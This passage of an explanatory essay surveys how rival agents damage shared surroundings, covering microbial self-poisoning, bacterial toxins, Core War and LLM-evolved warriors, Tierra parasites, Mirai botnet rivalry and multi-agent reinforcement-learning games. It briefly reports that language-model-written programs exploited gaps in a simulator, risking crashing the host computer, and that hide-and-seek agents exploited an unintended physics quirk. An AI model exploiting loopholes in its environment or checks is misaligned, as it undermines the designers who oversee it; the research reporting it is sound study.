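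The models disagree about whether the relative speed of behaviour and environment matters. Weitz and colleagues varied it a hundredfold, and this never changed whether the cycle died out. But in Betz and colleagues' calculations for a population in which everybody interacts, a mixed population was stable only if connections updated often enough, and they had to update more often when agents copied successful behaviour more readily. *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024) found that oscillations gave way to an equilibrium when local resources updated fast enough. The difference is not simply between shared and local environments, because the outcome also depended on relative speed in Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay's *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (2020), which studied environments that grow, decay or tip from one state to another.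 Weitz and colleagues' result therefore looks like a feature of their particular equations.

### Bacteria that acidify themselves to death

In all these models some agents survive the damage, but a real population may die out. Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018), in *Ecological suicide in microbes*, grew a soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus* in a shaken liquid containing 1% glucose. As the cells fed on the sugar, they released acids that lowered the pH from a neutral 7 to about 4, which they could not tolerate. The population went from growing to dying without levelling off. After 24 hours, the researchers found no living cells.

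To check that acidity was the cause, the researchers varied the concentration of phosphate buffer, which resists changes in pH. At 10 millimolar, the population died out. At 14 it died more slowly, and at 100 it survived.

At an intermediate concentration of 26 millimolar, the outcome depended on how many cells there were at the start. Dense populations died within a day, whereas sparse ones grew and survived. Each cell adds acid to the water they all share, so a large population reaches the lethal level sooner. In ordinary crowding, growth stops when the environment can't support any more cells, but here the acid left the environment unable to support any cells at all.

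Ratzke and colleagues then moved a hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid every day. At the intermediate buffer concentration, a dense population left few survivors, which grew well the next day and became dense again. The population therefore rose and fell without any rival or predator. These swings differed a lot between repeats, so the experiment shows that feedback can drive them, but not that they follow a regular cycle.

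Slowing the bacteria's growth could save them. Populations survived with less sugar, or with moderate doses of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt, although high doses killed them. A rival that mildly poisoned these bacteria could therefore help them survive.

Ratzke and colleagues selected the strains that changed pH most strongly from 119 soil bacteria, and about a quarter of those selected killed themselves when the liquid contained little buffer. In *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions*, *Pseudomonas veronii* died out after making its surroundings too alkaline. Buffer often changed the final pH only slightly in these experiments, but it saved populations by delaying the change. The study also found that higher density can help a population survive. *Corynebacterium ammoniagenes* grows better in the alkaline conditions it creates, so it needs a minimum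 number of cells to survive, and buffer raises that minimum.

No rival was present in the *Paenibacillus* flasks, so the acid was a by-product and not an attack. Ratzke and colleagues suggest that evolution has not eliminated bacteria that poison themselves this way because a cell that uses sugar quickly gains an advantage over slower cells, even if the acid later kills the whole population. They did not test this by letting fast and slow strains compete. If they are right, competition within the population could cause the collapse even though no cell gains from the acid itself.

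Soil may protect bacteria better than a shaken flask does. According to Bäcker and colleagues, most soil bacteria live in small, separate patches inside clumps of clay, and a cell effectively interacts only with others within about 20 micrometres. A population could therefore poison one patch while bacteria in nearby patches survived. But the range depends on how quickly neighbouring cells absorb a substance. Signals that cells don't absorb can act over several hundred micrometres, and acid might also spread further than a nutrient would.

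Neighbours can also undo the damage. *Two-tiered mutualism improves survival and competitiveness of cross-feeding soil bacteria* describes a *Bacillus* strain that, when grown alone, lowered the pH of its liquid from 7.0 to 4.1 and almost died out within two days. It survived when grown with a strain of *Delftia*, because the pH stayed at about 7.9. If *Bacillus* had eliminated *Delftia* as a competitor, it would have lost the species that kept its surroundings habitable.

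### Fighting inside a shared host

Parasites in the same host all depend on it, and virulence is the harm that their infection does to it. Some bacteria make bacteriocins, toxins that kill other bacteria but not the host, so fighting between parasites might protect the host. In *Bacteriocins, spite and virulence* (2004), Gardner, West and Buckling predicted that bacteria using these toxins would harm their host least when they were related to each other to an intermediate degree.

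Selection favours toxins, like other forms of spite, most at intermediate relatedness, where a producer has both relatives that benefit and unrelated rivals to kill. Bacteria there put more effort into killing each other and less into growth, and many die, so fewer live off the host.

A simple calculation shows a similar pattern for two strains, one that makes a toxin and one that is sensitive to it. If killing is proportional to how often the two meet, it varies with p(1 − p), where p is the producers' share of the infection. This is 0.09 when producers make up 10% or 90% and 0.25 when they make up half, so an even mixture has nearly three times as much killing. The calculation leaves out the burden of making the toxin and how toxin production evolves, both of which affect the prediction.

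Inglis and colleagues tested the idea in *Spite and virulence in the bacterium Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (2009), using caterpillars as hosts. As predicted, virulence was lowest when toxin producers made up an intermediate share of the infection. The experiment used the producers' share as a proxy for relatedness, and an infection with many strains might behave differently.

A host gains from this conflict only because the weapon does not damage it. If the bacteria fought with acid that also burned the host's tissue, more fighting could mean more harm. Rivals can therefore attack each other heavily without ruining the host they share. Bacteria can also destroy the host without ever attacking other bacteria, as *Paenibacillus* did.

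### Letting agents evolve how much they change their surroundings

In the experiments and models so far, the agents' effect on their surroundings was mostly fixed. In *Dynamics of niche construction in adaptable populations evolving in diverse environments*, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) simulated populations in which this effect could evolve. Each agent had genes for the conditions it preferred, how wide a range it tolerated, its mutation rate, and how much it raised or lowered the state of any niche in which it reproduced. A niche with a higher state had room for more agents. Lowering the state left less room for everyone and could make the niche less attractive to competitors. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier compare this to pines whose fallen needles feed fires, at the expense of trees less able to survive them.

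Changes accumulated from one generation to the next, but half of what had built up disappeared each time:

change now = ½ × change in the last generation + sum of what the agents add or remove

Suppose a single niche has a state of 0.6, which gives it room for 600 agents, and the agents together lower its state by 0.2 every generation. The accumulated damage is 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.35, and it approaches 0.4. The niche's capacity falls from 600 agents to 400, 300, 250 and eventually 200, even though each generation does the same amount of damage. If the agents could leave once the damage had reached 0.4, only 0.05 would remain after three generations.

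With only one niche, the agents had nowhere to go, and the population died out in all ten runs. In half of these runs the agents had been lowering the state of the niche, and in the other half raising it. Raising it was also dangerous because conditions changed faster than the agents could adapt. With 20 niches, four of ten populations died out, compared with three with 50 niches and two with 100. The differences among these last three figures could easily be due to chance, but the gap between one niche and 20 is less likely to be.

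These counts come from runs with global competition, in which all agents competed with each other to reproduce. With 100 niches, populations crowded into a narrow band of them. In nine of the ten runs, they then moved towards one end of the range in a kind of arms race. Once the agents happened to push their niche in one direction, those that preferred the new conditions did best, and their descendants moved into the next niche and pushed further.

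In one run, the agents spent many generations making their niches uninhabitable, moving to the niches on either side, and returning when the damage had faded. Then some agents began to raise the state of the niche, and an extinction followed because the population mutated too slowly to adapt. Being able to leave kept the damage from killing the population, but also let the damaging behaviour continue.

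With local competition, agents competed separately for the places in each niche. They raised the state of some niches and lowered that of others, so the niches became more varied. The population also became more genetically diverse, but agents within the same niche behaved far more alike, with about a hundredth of the variance under global competition. Under global competition, agents evolved to tolerate a wider range of conditions, while under local competition they evolved faster mutation. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier think that tolerant agents, which can live in many niches, would have made it harder for the inhabitants of any one niche to change it in a consistent direction. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

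Local competition can favour spite, as Gardner and West argued, but the simulation does not show whether agents accepted a loss in order to harm their competitors. The niches with a lowered state are therefore not enough to establish spite. Agents also lost nothing directly by changing a niche, and they could not adjust their behaviour to its state, so they couldn't respond to a niche nearing collapse by damaging it less. Restraint had to come from mutation and selection over several generations, or from agents leaving.

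### When the damage arrives too late

An agent that looks ahead can include delayed damage in its decision. Suppose an attacker gains 1 now and loses 3 after t rounds. With the discount factor γ from the stochastic game, the later loss deters the attack if 3γᵗ is more than 1. When γ is 0.9, this holds for delays of up to 10 rounds. If half the damage falls on others, the attacker loses only 1.5, which deters the attack only for delays of up to 3 rounds. Damage that is both slow and widely shared is therefore especially hard to prevent.

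Evolving populations do not look ahead, so damage restrains them only if it reduces the attackers' success before their descendants have taken over and while there is still something left to save. In the conservation game, fast damage did this because it fell on the defectors' own patches. In Weitz and colleagues' model, the damage took effect too late to prevent a decline but early enough for a recovery. That recovery depends on the assumption that the environment can always improve once restraint returns. The *Paenibacillus* cells could not recover because the acid killed them all.

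A delay can also help if something repairs the environment in the meantime. Buffer gave bacteria more time, and *Paenibacillus* populations that survived the day were transferred to fresh liquid. But a delay also weakens the incentive to stop causing damage. For example, an agent that expects someone to clean the disk every night has little reason to limit the files it leaves.

Agents can also respond to a warning sign before the damage occurs. Ratzke and colleagues cite research on several species of *Burkholderia*, bacteria that use chemical signals to detect crowding. Ordinary strains respond by changing their metabolism, which keeps them from killing themselves. Mutants that can't detect the signals don't make this change and die out. Such signals could also restrain competing strains, but only if most of them respond. A strain that ignored the signals might gain while the others held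 back, until it became common enough to ruin the environment for all of them.

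## What happens when rival programs share one computer?

A program is itself part of the computer's memory, so any rival that can write to that part can destroy it. The rival may be able to do this directly, whereas an acid or a toxin has to pass through water, soil or tissue to reach its target.

In Core War, a game that D. G. Jones and A. K. Dewdney created in 1984, rival programs compete in one computer's memory. Two players each write a program, as the magazine column *Computer Recreations* explains, and both programs are loaded into a ring of memory cells in which the last cell is next to the first. The ring usually has 8,000 cells. A simulator then alternates between the programs, running one instruction at a time, while the players can only watch. The programs, which players call warriors, aren't given their opponents' locations.

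Instructions and data share one ring of cells, and any warrior may overwrite any cell. Instructions can copy a cell's contents elsewhere, do arithmetic on them, or jump to another cell. A warrior with a single process dies if it tries to execute a cell that holds plain data. The fight is a draw if both warriors are still running when time runs out.

### A battle in twenty cells

*CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which language-model agents compete at writing programs, includes Core War and presents the program Dwarf as a minimal attacker. Dwarf's original version occupies four memory cells, one for a counter and three for a loop. The loop adds 5 to the counter, writes a zero into the cell the counter points to, and jumps back to its start. The zero works as a bomb because it counts as data, which a program can't execute.

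An even simpler program, Imp, is a single instruction that copies itself into the next cell. On the next turn, the simulator executes the copy, which copies itself again, so Imp moves around the ring one cell at a time.

Suppose the ring has only 20 cells, numbered 0 to 19. Dwarf occupies cells 1 to 4, Imp starts in cell 8, and Dwarf moves first.

| Turn | Dwarf | Imp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Points its counter at cell 5 | Copies itself from 8 to 9 |
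| 2 | Bombs cell 5 | Copies itself from 9 to 10 |
| 3 | Jumps back | Copies itself from 10 to 11 |
| 4 | Points its counter at cell 10 | Copies itself from 11 to 12 |
| 5 | Bombs cell 10 | Copies itself from 12 to 13 |
| 6 | Jumps back | Copies itself from 13 to 14 |
| 7 | Points its counter at cell 15 | Copies itself from 14 to 15 |
| 8 | Bombs cell 15 | Has to execute cell 15, finds a zero and dies |

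Had Imp started in cell 9, every bomb would have missed it, and it would have begun to overwrite Dwarf on turn 12.

Dwarf never hits itself in this ring because its bombs land only in cells 5, 10, 15 and 0, over and over. In a ring of 21 cells, the fifth bomb would land in cell 4, on Dwarf's own jump instruction, and Dwarf would die on its next turn. The full ring of 8,000 cells is safe because 8,000 is a multiple of 5. Dwarf's immunity therefore depends on the size of the ring, unlike that of a colicin producer, which carries its own antidote.

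Dwarf also deliberately rewrites itself, since the counter it keeps changing is one of its own cells. The simulator treats that cell like any other, so a rival can change it too. When two Dwarfs fight, one's bomb may hit the other's counter instead of an instruction. The victim then keeps running but bombs different cells.

### Bombing, copying and scanning

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) describes three common strategies. The first is bombing, used by Dwarf, in which a warrior scatters data cells around the ring without first locating its rival. The second is copying, in which a warrior writes duplicates of its code elsewhere so that it can survive the loss of one copy. The duplicates also overwrite whatever was there before. The third is scanning, in which a warrior searches for its opponent before it strikes. Scanning uses up turns but avoids wasting bombs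 on empty cells.

A scanner that finds its rival and overwrites it is attacking directly. Bombing is closer to an environmental attack, because it makes part of the ring deadly whether or not a program is there. The distinction is less clear than it was on the server, because the same zero can damage a program directly if it lands on one or remain as a hazard if it lands in an empty cell.

A warrior can also detect attacks by monitoring the memory around it. An early warrior, Raidar, kept a strip of 100 marked cells on each side of itself and checked them regularly. If one strip changed, Raidar copied itself to the far side of the damage and laid out a new strip.

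### Letting a language model write the warriors

Kumar and colleagues at MIT and the company Sakana AI studied warriors that evolve against their predecessors. They named their method Digital Red Queen after a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting just to keep up with rivals that are adapting too.

The method starts with one warrior, w₀. In round t it searches for a new warrior that does best in a battle with all the earlier winners at once:

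wₜ = the program w that maximises the expected value of Fitness(w; w₀, …, wₜ₋₁)

The expectation is an average over different starting positions. Earlier winners stay in the contest unchanged, so each new warrior faces one more opponent than the last. The team also tried versions that kept fewer earlier winners, such as only the latest one.

Fitness depends on how long a warrior survives and how many others survive alongside it. If N warriors fight for T time steps, the simulator awards N/T points at each step, divided equally among those still alive. If all ten warriors in a battle survive, each gets 1 point. If one dies at the very start, each of the other nine gets 1.11, even those that played no part in killing it. A warrior that eliminates all nine rivals at the very start gets 10. As in the contest for a fixed prize, area-wide destruction is worth far more than removing a single rival.

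Each round of the search keeps a grid of warriors, sorted by how many processes they start and how much of the memory they use. A process is a separate thread of execution, and a warrior dies only when all its processes have stopped. Each square holds the best warrior of its type found so far. The search picks a stored warrior at random, changes it, tests the new version in battle, and keeps it if its square is empty or if it outscores the warrior already there. When all warriors competed for a single square instead, the search did worse, especially in later rounds.

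The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, makes the changes. It receives a short manual for Redcode, the language of Core War, along with a program and an instruction to improve it. It isn't given the results of the battles and doesn't take part in them. It acts like mutation in biology, except that its changes are informed guesses. Most random changes would break a program like this, so a search without the model would be possible but very slow. In preliminary tests, larger models did not do significantly better.

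### Specialists and generalists

A warrior that the model wrote in one attempt, without any search, beat 1.7% of 294 human-written opponents on average. Kumar and colleagues then ran a separate 1,000-step search against each opponent. Together, the resulting specialists defeated or tied with 283 of the 294 (96%), but a single specialist defeated or tied with only 27.9% on average (about 82).

The collective figure can be high even if each specialist succeeds against only a minority of opponents. If ten programs each defeated or tied with a random 28% of the opponents, together they would succeed against about 96%. Real programs' successes would overlap more, since some opponents are hard for every program, but there were 294 specialists, and each had trained against one of the opponents in the count. The 28% figure is a better guide to how a specialist would do with an opponent it hadn't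 trained against.

The team then ran the full method 96 times over several rounds, starting each run from a different human-written warrior, and tested the winners against 317 human-written programs. On average, winners from later rounds beat or tied more of these unfamiliar opponents, whatever the length of the history. One warrior, which Kumar and colleagues selected as an example, beat 80% of the human-written programs and tied another 4%.

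A longer history also produced fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles like the one among the three strains of *E. coli*. Warriors that faced up to ten predecessors formed 77% fewer cycles than those that faced only the latest one. A trick that works only against the latest winner is less useful when a warrior must also face earlier winners.

The best warriors tended to start many processes but use little of the memory. Among warriors with few processes, those that spread widely through memory did better. Being hard to kill therefore seems to have mattered more than reaching many cells, though Kumar and colleagues caution that the averages behind these findings combine scores against different opponents.

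### What the warriors had in common

Winners from the separate runs also became more alike in their behaviour, which Kumar and colleagues defined as a warrior's scores against each human-written program. The winners' code remained as varied as before when the team compared it using a model that turns text into numbers. Sakana AI's own summary, *Digital Red Queen*, compares this to birds and bats, which evolved wings separately.

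The trend was weak and did not appear in every run, and Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by combining many runs. If it continued along the curve they fitted, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Behaviour also changed less from round to round within each run, but this is partly because of the method, since a new opponent makes less difference when there are already nine others.

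Warriors with similar scores may use different tactics, since one could beat an opponent by bombing and another by copying. Some of the convergence might also reflect improvement, because any two warriors that beat everyone would have similar records, however they fought. All the runs used the same language model, search method and scoring rule, so a different set-up might have led to different behaviour.

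The arms race was also one-sided, because the old winners could not respond to the new ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that future versions could let many programs evolve at the same time, as microbes do.

### A simulator that nobody can break

Every warrior depends on the simulator, which stores the ring and gives out the turns, but no Redcode instruction can damage it. A warrior can fill nearly all of the ring with zeros and lose nothing, as long as it doesn't overwrite its own cells, and it can write new code over the zeros when it needs the space. In terms of the earlier two-agent model, attacks cause no collateral damage to the simulator, so this shared dependency doesn't limit destruction. The scoring doesn't reward restraint either, because a sole survivor gets every point no matter how much of the ring it has overwritten.

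The simulator is this safe only because people maintain its protections. Kumar and colleagues had to add protection to theirs because programs written by the language model exploited gaps in it, for example by making numbers grow exponentially. That growth could have slowed or crashed the real computer running the simulator, and a crash would have stopped every warrior, including the one responsible.

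### Parasites that need their hosts' code

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs compete. Ray had noted that structures in simulations like Core War demolish one another on contact, so he gave each program its own block of memory. Other programs could read and run the code in that block but could not write to it.

Ray started Tierra with one program of 80 instructions that could only reproduce, and let random errors alter its descendants. These programs are in exploitation competition for space in a memory of 60,000 instructions and for processor time, which they need to copy themselves. When the memory is about 80% full, the system starts to delete programs. It usually deletes the oldest first, but it deletes programs sooner if they have made many errors.

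One such error produced a parasite. Programs in Tierra navigate their own code by searching for marker patterns. A single altered bit turned the marker for the start of one program's copying routine into the marker for the program's end, so the program measured its own length as 45 instructions. Its offspring received only those 45 and had no copying routine. They could still reproduce by running a neighbour's, and their small size gave them an advantage over their hosts. The parasites did not harm their hosts directly, but they outcompeted them for space.

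The parasites could not take over completely, because they depended on the hosts' code to copy themselves. When hosts became scarce, the parasites kept trying to copy themselves, but most had no copying routine within reach. Their failed attempts counted as errors, so the system deleted them sooner, and the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in cycles, much like predators and prey.

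Some hosts evolved resistance, and at least one parasite evolved a way around it. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine took over the parasite's processor and used it to make more hyper-parasites from then on. Hyper-parasites could also reproduce alone, so they did not depend on the parasites, which they drove to extinction.

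Parasites could also preserve variety. Ray let hosts of 20 different sizes compete with mutation switched off, and only the eight smallest sizes survived. When he added a parasite to the same starting community, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite. He reports comparing two communities, so chance may have played a part. Parasites are probably not peculiar to Tierra, since Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg say they seem inevitable in evolving systems that replicate.

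### Malware that locks the door behind it

Malicious programs compete on real machines, which can crash and which their owners can switch off. Mirai, which appeared in 2016, infected routers, cameras and video recorders that still had their factory passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reports a peak of about 600,000 infections. Mirai's operators used these devices as a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under common control, to flood websites with traffic until the sites failed.

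Once on a device, Mirai stopped competing malware, including other versions of Mirai, and shut down the remote-login services that such malware often used to get in. Stopping a rival's program is a direct attack, while shutting down the services is an environmental attack by blocking, because it changes the device so that the next rival can't get in. Mirai was already inside, so the change didn't affect it. Like bacteria whose toxins kill other bacteria but spare the host, Mirai could do both without disabling the device.

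A hypothetical case shows why it could be worthwhile for malware to block the way in after infecting a device. Suppose a hijacked device earns its controller a fixed amount each day. Each day there is a 10% chance that a rival evicts the malware and a 5% chance that the device restarts, which wipes the malware from memory. The controller can expect to keep the device for about 7 days. If the malware keeps all rivals out, only a restart can remove it, so the expected time rises to 20 days and expected earnings nearly triple.

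Antonakakis and colleagues report that Mirai did not survive a restart. A restart would presumably also bring back the services Mirai had closed, ending its block on rivals and leaving the device open to whichever malware found it first.

Digital Guardian's *BrickerBot, Mirai and the IoT Malware Knife Fight* describes Hajime, a worm that also closed the openings Mirai used, but for a different reason. Someone who wanted only to keep devices away from Mirai could even wreck them, while an operator who wants to use or rent out a device needs it to keep running.

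That need still leaves plenty of room for conflict. Suppose two rival groups each run a cryptocurrency-mining program on the same machine, which can earn 10 a day. The programs split the processor time equally, so each group earns 5. If one group evicts the other, it earns 10, unless the struggle disables the machine. Eviction is therefore worthwhile if the risk of disabling the machine is below one half, as in the two-agent model when a lone attacker takes everything that survives. Stopping another program is probably much less risky than that. The need for a working host would deter these groups from crashing it, but not from evicting each other. It might also deter them from slowing the machine so badly that the owner noticed and removed both programs.

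Mirai's creators released its source code in 2016, and competing operators were soon running dozens of variants. Trend Micro's *Worm War* describes criminal groups taking routers from one another with code that anyone can find online. According to the report, the most powerful botnet is the one with the most routers, so each group has a reason to keep taking more.

Griffioen's *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* used 7,500 decoy devices to follow this conflict and recorded 300 million infection attempts. Malware authors adopted their competitors' strategies over time, and particular strains were closely tied to particular networks. This pattern resembles the patches of bacteria on the undisturbed agar plates, but it may only mean that customers of the same internet provider tend to own the same devices.

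Griffioen also found that Mirai and its variants would die out if their operators did not constantly infect new devices. Tierra's parasites declined whenever they ran short of hosts, but a botnet's operators can rebuild it after losses, so a drop in infected devices limits it less.

In March 2026, the US Justice Department announced that it had taken down the servers controlling several large botnets, including Kimwolf, a distant descendant of Mirai. Kimwolf then split into more than 20 competing botnets, according to Nokia figures cited in Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*. The number of devices available for attacks each day rose from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million. Other operators may have gained from the removal of a dominant competitor, though these figures don't establish that the takedown caused the increase.

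The takedown did not fix the weaknesses that let malware in. Immediately afterwards, Censys counted fewer devices exposing the service that Kimwolf exploits, but within months the number was almost back to its level of a year before the takedown. In July 2026, more than 500,000 internet hosts were still running a web server program that its developers had abandoned in 2005. With so many vulnerable devices, a botnet operator has little reason to conserve them.

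## What do agents trained by trial and error learn to do to a rival's surroundings?

A programmer wrote the code that made Mirai shut out competing malware, but agents can also discover such tactics themselves. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to a higher numerical reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same world at once, so what works for one depends on what the others have learned.

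When a trained agent damages a rival's surroundings, it has usually learned by trial and error that doing so increases its reward. Designers choose what the agents can change and what earns reward, and both choices affect what the agents learn. Most of the experiments here date from 2017 to 2022 and trained small neural networks that began by acting at random. They are too old to show what AI can do now, but they still help show which incentives lead to attacks.

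### Removing a rival to get its apples

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) puts two agents in a game called Gathering. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it picks, and the apple grows back after a set time. Each agent can also fire a beam. Hits earn no points, but two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. The agents can change their surroundings only by picking apples, so the game combines exploitation competition with direct attack.

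After 40 million steps of training, agents fired at their rivals more often when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples are scarce, removing a rival leaves more for the attacker. Suppose an agent can pick at most 10 apples a minute. If 8 grow back each minute, two peaceful agents get 4 each, while an agent on its own gets all 8. If 30 grow back, each agent gets 10 whether or not the other is there. Leibo and colleagues found that agents did not learn to attack when apples were very abundant, however much weight they gave to future rewards.

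The researchers then matched aggressive agents with peaceful ones to estimate the payoffs. In most cases where individual and collective interests conflicted, the game was a prisoner's dilemma. Two aggressive agents tended to take turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never did.

Agents with larger networks attacked more, because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience attacked less, because the extra experience helped them more with dodging than with aiming. A peaceful agent may therefore not have learned how to hit its rival. Greater ability doesn't always lead to conflict. In a hunting game from the same study, agents with larger networks cooperated more, because cooperation was the hard thing to learn in that game.

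### Fighting that saves the orchard

Apples in Gathering always grow back, so the agents can't ruin their food supply. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) uses a game where overharvesting can ruin it, because an apple's chance of growing back depends on how many other apples are still nearby.

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
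|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never grows back |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| More than 4 | 10% | 10 steps |

The orchard resets after 1,000 steps. Agents earn points only for apples, and one hit from a beam removes an agent for 25 steps. An agent playing alone learned to harvest apples without exhausting the supply.

For about 900 games, groups of twelve agents wandered around and picked apples as they came across them, and the orchard stayed healthy. They then became so good at picking that they stripped the orchard about halfway through each game. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random. After about 1,500 games, they began to shoot each other, at first only when apples were very scarce and later when apples were more plentiful. The harvest recovered and slightly exceeded its original level.

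The shooting helped because an agent that is out of the game can't pick apples. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents often used up the apples before the game ended. The beam removed rivals without damaging the trees, much as some bacterial toxins kill competitors but spare the host. But the group could have collected more. Late in training, agents that used the beam did better than those that did not, whatever the others did, even though the group collected the most when seven members did not use it.

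In another version, only one of the twelve agents had a beam. It learned to keep the others out of one part of the map, where it generally maintained plenty of apples, and it collected more than they did. The other eleven picked most of the remaining area bare. An agent with its own territory benefits from leaving apples to regrow, whereas in an open area another agent will probably pick them first.

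Exclusion also increased inequality. When walls divided the orchard into regions with one entrance each and all twelve agents had beams, the first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the rewards for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally productive, but never did on a map where one region was richer. With more entrances or no walls, learning first gave no such advantage. Exclusion can therefore protect part of a shared resource, but the other agents still compete for the rest.

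### Locked ramps and moving boxes

Agents playing hide-and-seek could change much more of their surroundings. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) placed teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move the boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

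At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point otherwise, while the seekers received the opposite score. Neither team earned points for moving or locking objects. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, and nobody scored during that time. Each team had to learn to counter the other's strategies.

| Approximate games played so far | Team that adapts | What it learns |
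|---|---|---|
| 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers | Move a ramp to the shelter and jump in |
| 110 million | Hiders | Take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers | Bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders | Lock all the unused boxes before building |

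Locking the ramps away is an environmental attack because it removes a tool the seekers rely on. The hiders lose little apart from time, since they don't need ramps to build a shelter. But time could be a serious limit. Teams with only one or two hiders often could not lock every box, and the hiders' average score kept falling even after they had learned to try. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more.

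The seekers responded to the locked ramps by changing their own behaviour. They couldn't move a locked ramp, but they could still climb it to get on top of a box, then ride the box. Riding works because of a quirk in the simulation, which lets agents push themselves along even when they aren't touching the ground. An agent that holds the box beneath it moves the box too. Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to end the arms race, so they had also missed this weakness.

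Agents went through fewer stages when their surroundings varied less from game to game. They also failed to reach the ramp-locking stage when each training update used too little experience.

Hide-and-seek shows that agents can learn to attack a rival's surroundings without being rewarded for it. But it can't show whether a shared dependency would restrain them, because no outcome can be bad for both sides, as in Shapley's original stochastic game. The world also resets after 240 steps, before lasting damage could build up.

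### The same game with a pretrained model

*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) returned to hide-and-seek with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a model that already had broad knowledge of objects and tools. One hider prepared the scene before one seeker took over. The 2019 agents had received the positions of visible objects as numbers, but these agents saw only first-person images and acted by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, each agent reviewed its own attempts and wrote down lessons for the next round.

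The hiders built a shelter from panels by round 4, within at most 20 games, compared with about 25 million in 2019. The seekers crossed a wall with a ramp by round 10, within at most 50 games, compared with about 100 million in 2019. In one game, a seeker's jump fell short, so it moved the ramp closer and tried again. An agent that can correct itself within a game can respond much faster to a rival's changes.

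Chi and colleagues warn against treating these numbers as a direct comparison of learning efficiency. The 2019 agents had to learn everything from scratch, whereas a pretrained model starts with knowledge of what a ramp is for. Its training data may even have included accounts of the 2019 experiment. The researchers also describe only one run of hide-and-seek and don't compare it with agents that kept no notes, so it is unclear how much the written lessons helped.

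The experiment repeats the shelters and ramps of the original, but hiders are not reported to have learned to lock the ramps away, which was the clearest environmental attack in the original.

### Replanting the field

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of more than 50 games for testing how trained agents behave with unfamiliar partners and rivals. In one game, Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players share a field of 348 berry plants, with 116 each of red, green and blue. Eight players prefer red berries and eight prefer green. A player earns 2 points for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 point for any other. It can also change the colour of any plant whose berry isn't ripe.

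At each step, an unripe berry has a probability of ripening of

0.000005 × the number of plants of its colour.

Planting more red makes red berries ripen faster and the others more slowly. Green berries ripen more slowly because each red plant takes a place where a green one could have grown. The game contains no toxin, despite its name.

The table shows the most each player could earn over a full game of 2,000 steps, assuming that players eat every berry as soon as it ripens, each get the same number, and take their favourite colour first. The calculation ignores the time that planting takes.

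| Plants in the field | Each player that prefers red | Each player that prefers green |
|---|---|---|
| 116 of each colour | 42 | 42 |
| 174 red and 174 green | 76 | 76 |
| 232 red and 116 green | 84 | 59 |
| 348 red | 151 | 76 |

Replacing the blue plants helps everyone, because no player prefers them. If players who prefer red then start replacing the green plants, those who prefer green lose at first. But once the whole field is red, they are back at 76, because there are enough berries to make up for the less preferred color. Whether replanting harms a rival can therefore depend on how far it goes.

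The first few plantings add little to the total harvest. Turning one blue plant red in an evenly mixed field adds only 0.02 berries over the whole game, although it also replaces about two blue berries with red ones. When 231 plants are already red, turning the last blue one red adds 4.6 berries. Planting also takes time that a player could spend eating, and everyone shares the benefit, so players are tempted to leave the work to others, and agents learning by trial and error get little early evidence that planting is worthwhile.

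An earlier release, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), reports results for three learning algorithms. Agents trained on their own rewards averaged between 33 and 64 points when they played among themselves, compared with −18 for agents that acted at random. Training agents on the group's rewards raised the score substantially for two of the algorithms, to as much as 92, and slightly lowered it for the third. But in one test with unfamiliar players, agents trained on the group's rewards scored 14 to 39, while those trained on their own rewards scored 126 to 140. We can't tell from the scores how often one side suppressed the other's crop, because they don't include which colours the agents planted.

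Players in this game take on the colour of whatever they last planted, so others can see what they have done to the field. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020), which used 24 players and five colours, compares this to honest signalling. But agents can learn to manipulate such a signal. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), agents that had not planted recently could turn grey, which made them look like free-riders. Once nearly all the plants were one colour, even agents that had done their share had little left to replant. They learned to recolour berries rapidly just to avoid looking like free-riders, until the designers changed the rules. An observer might have mistaken this replanting for an attack.

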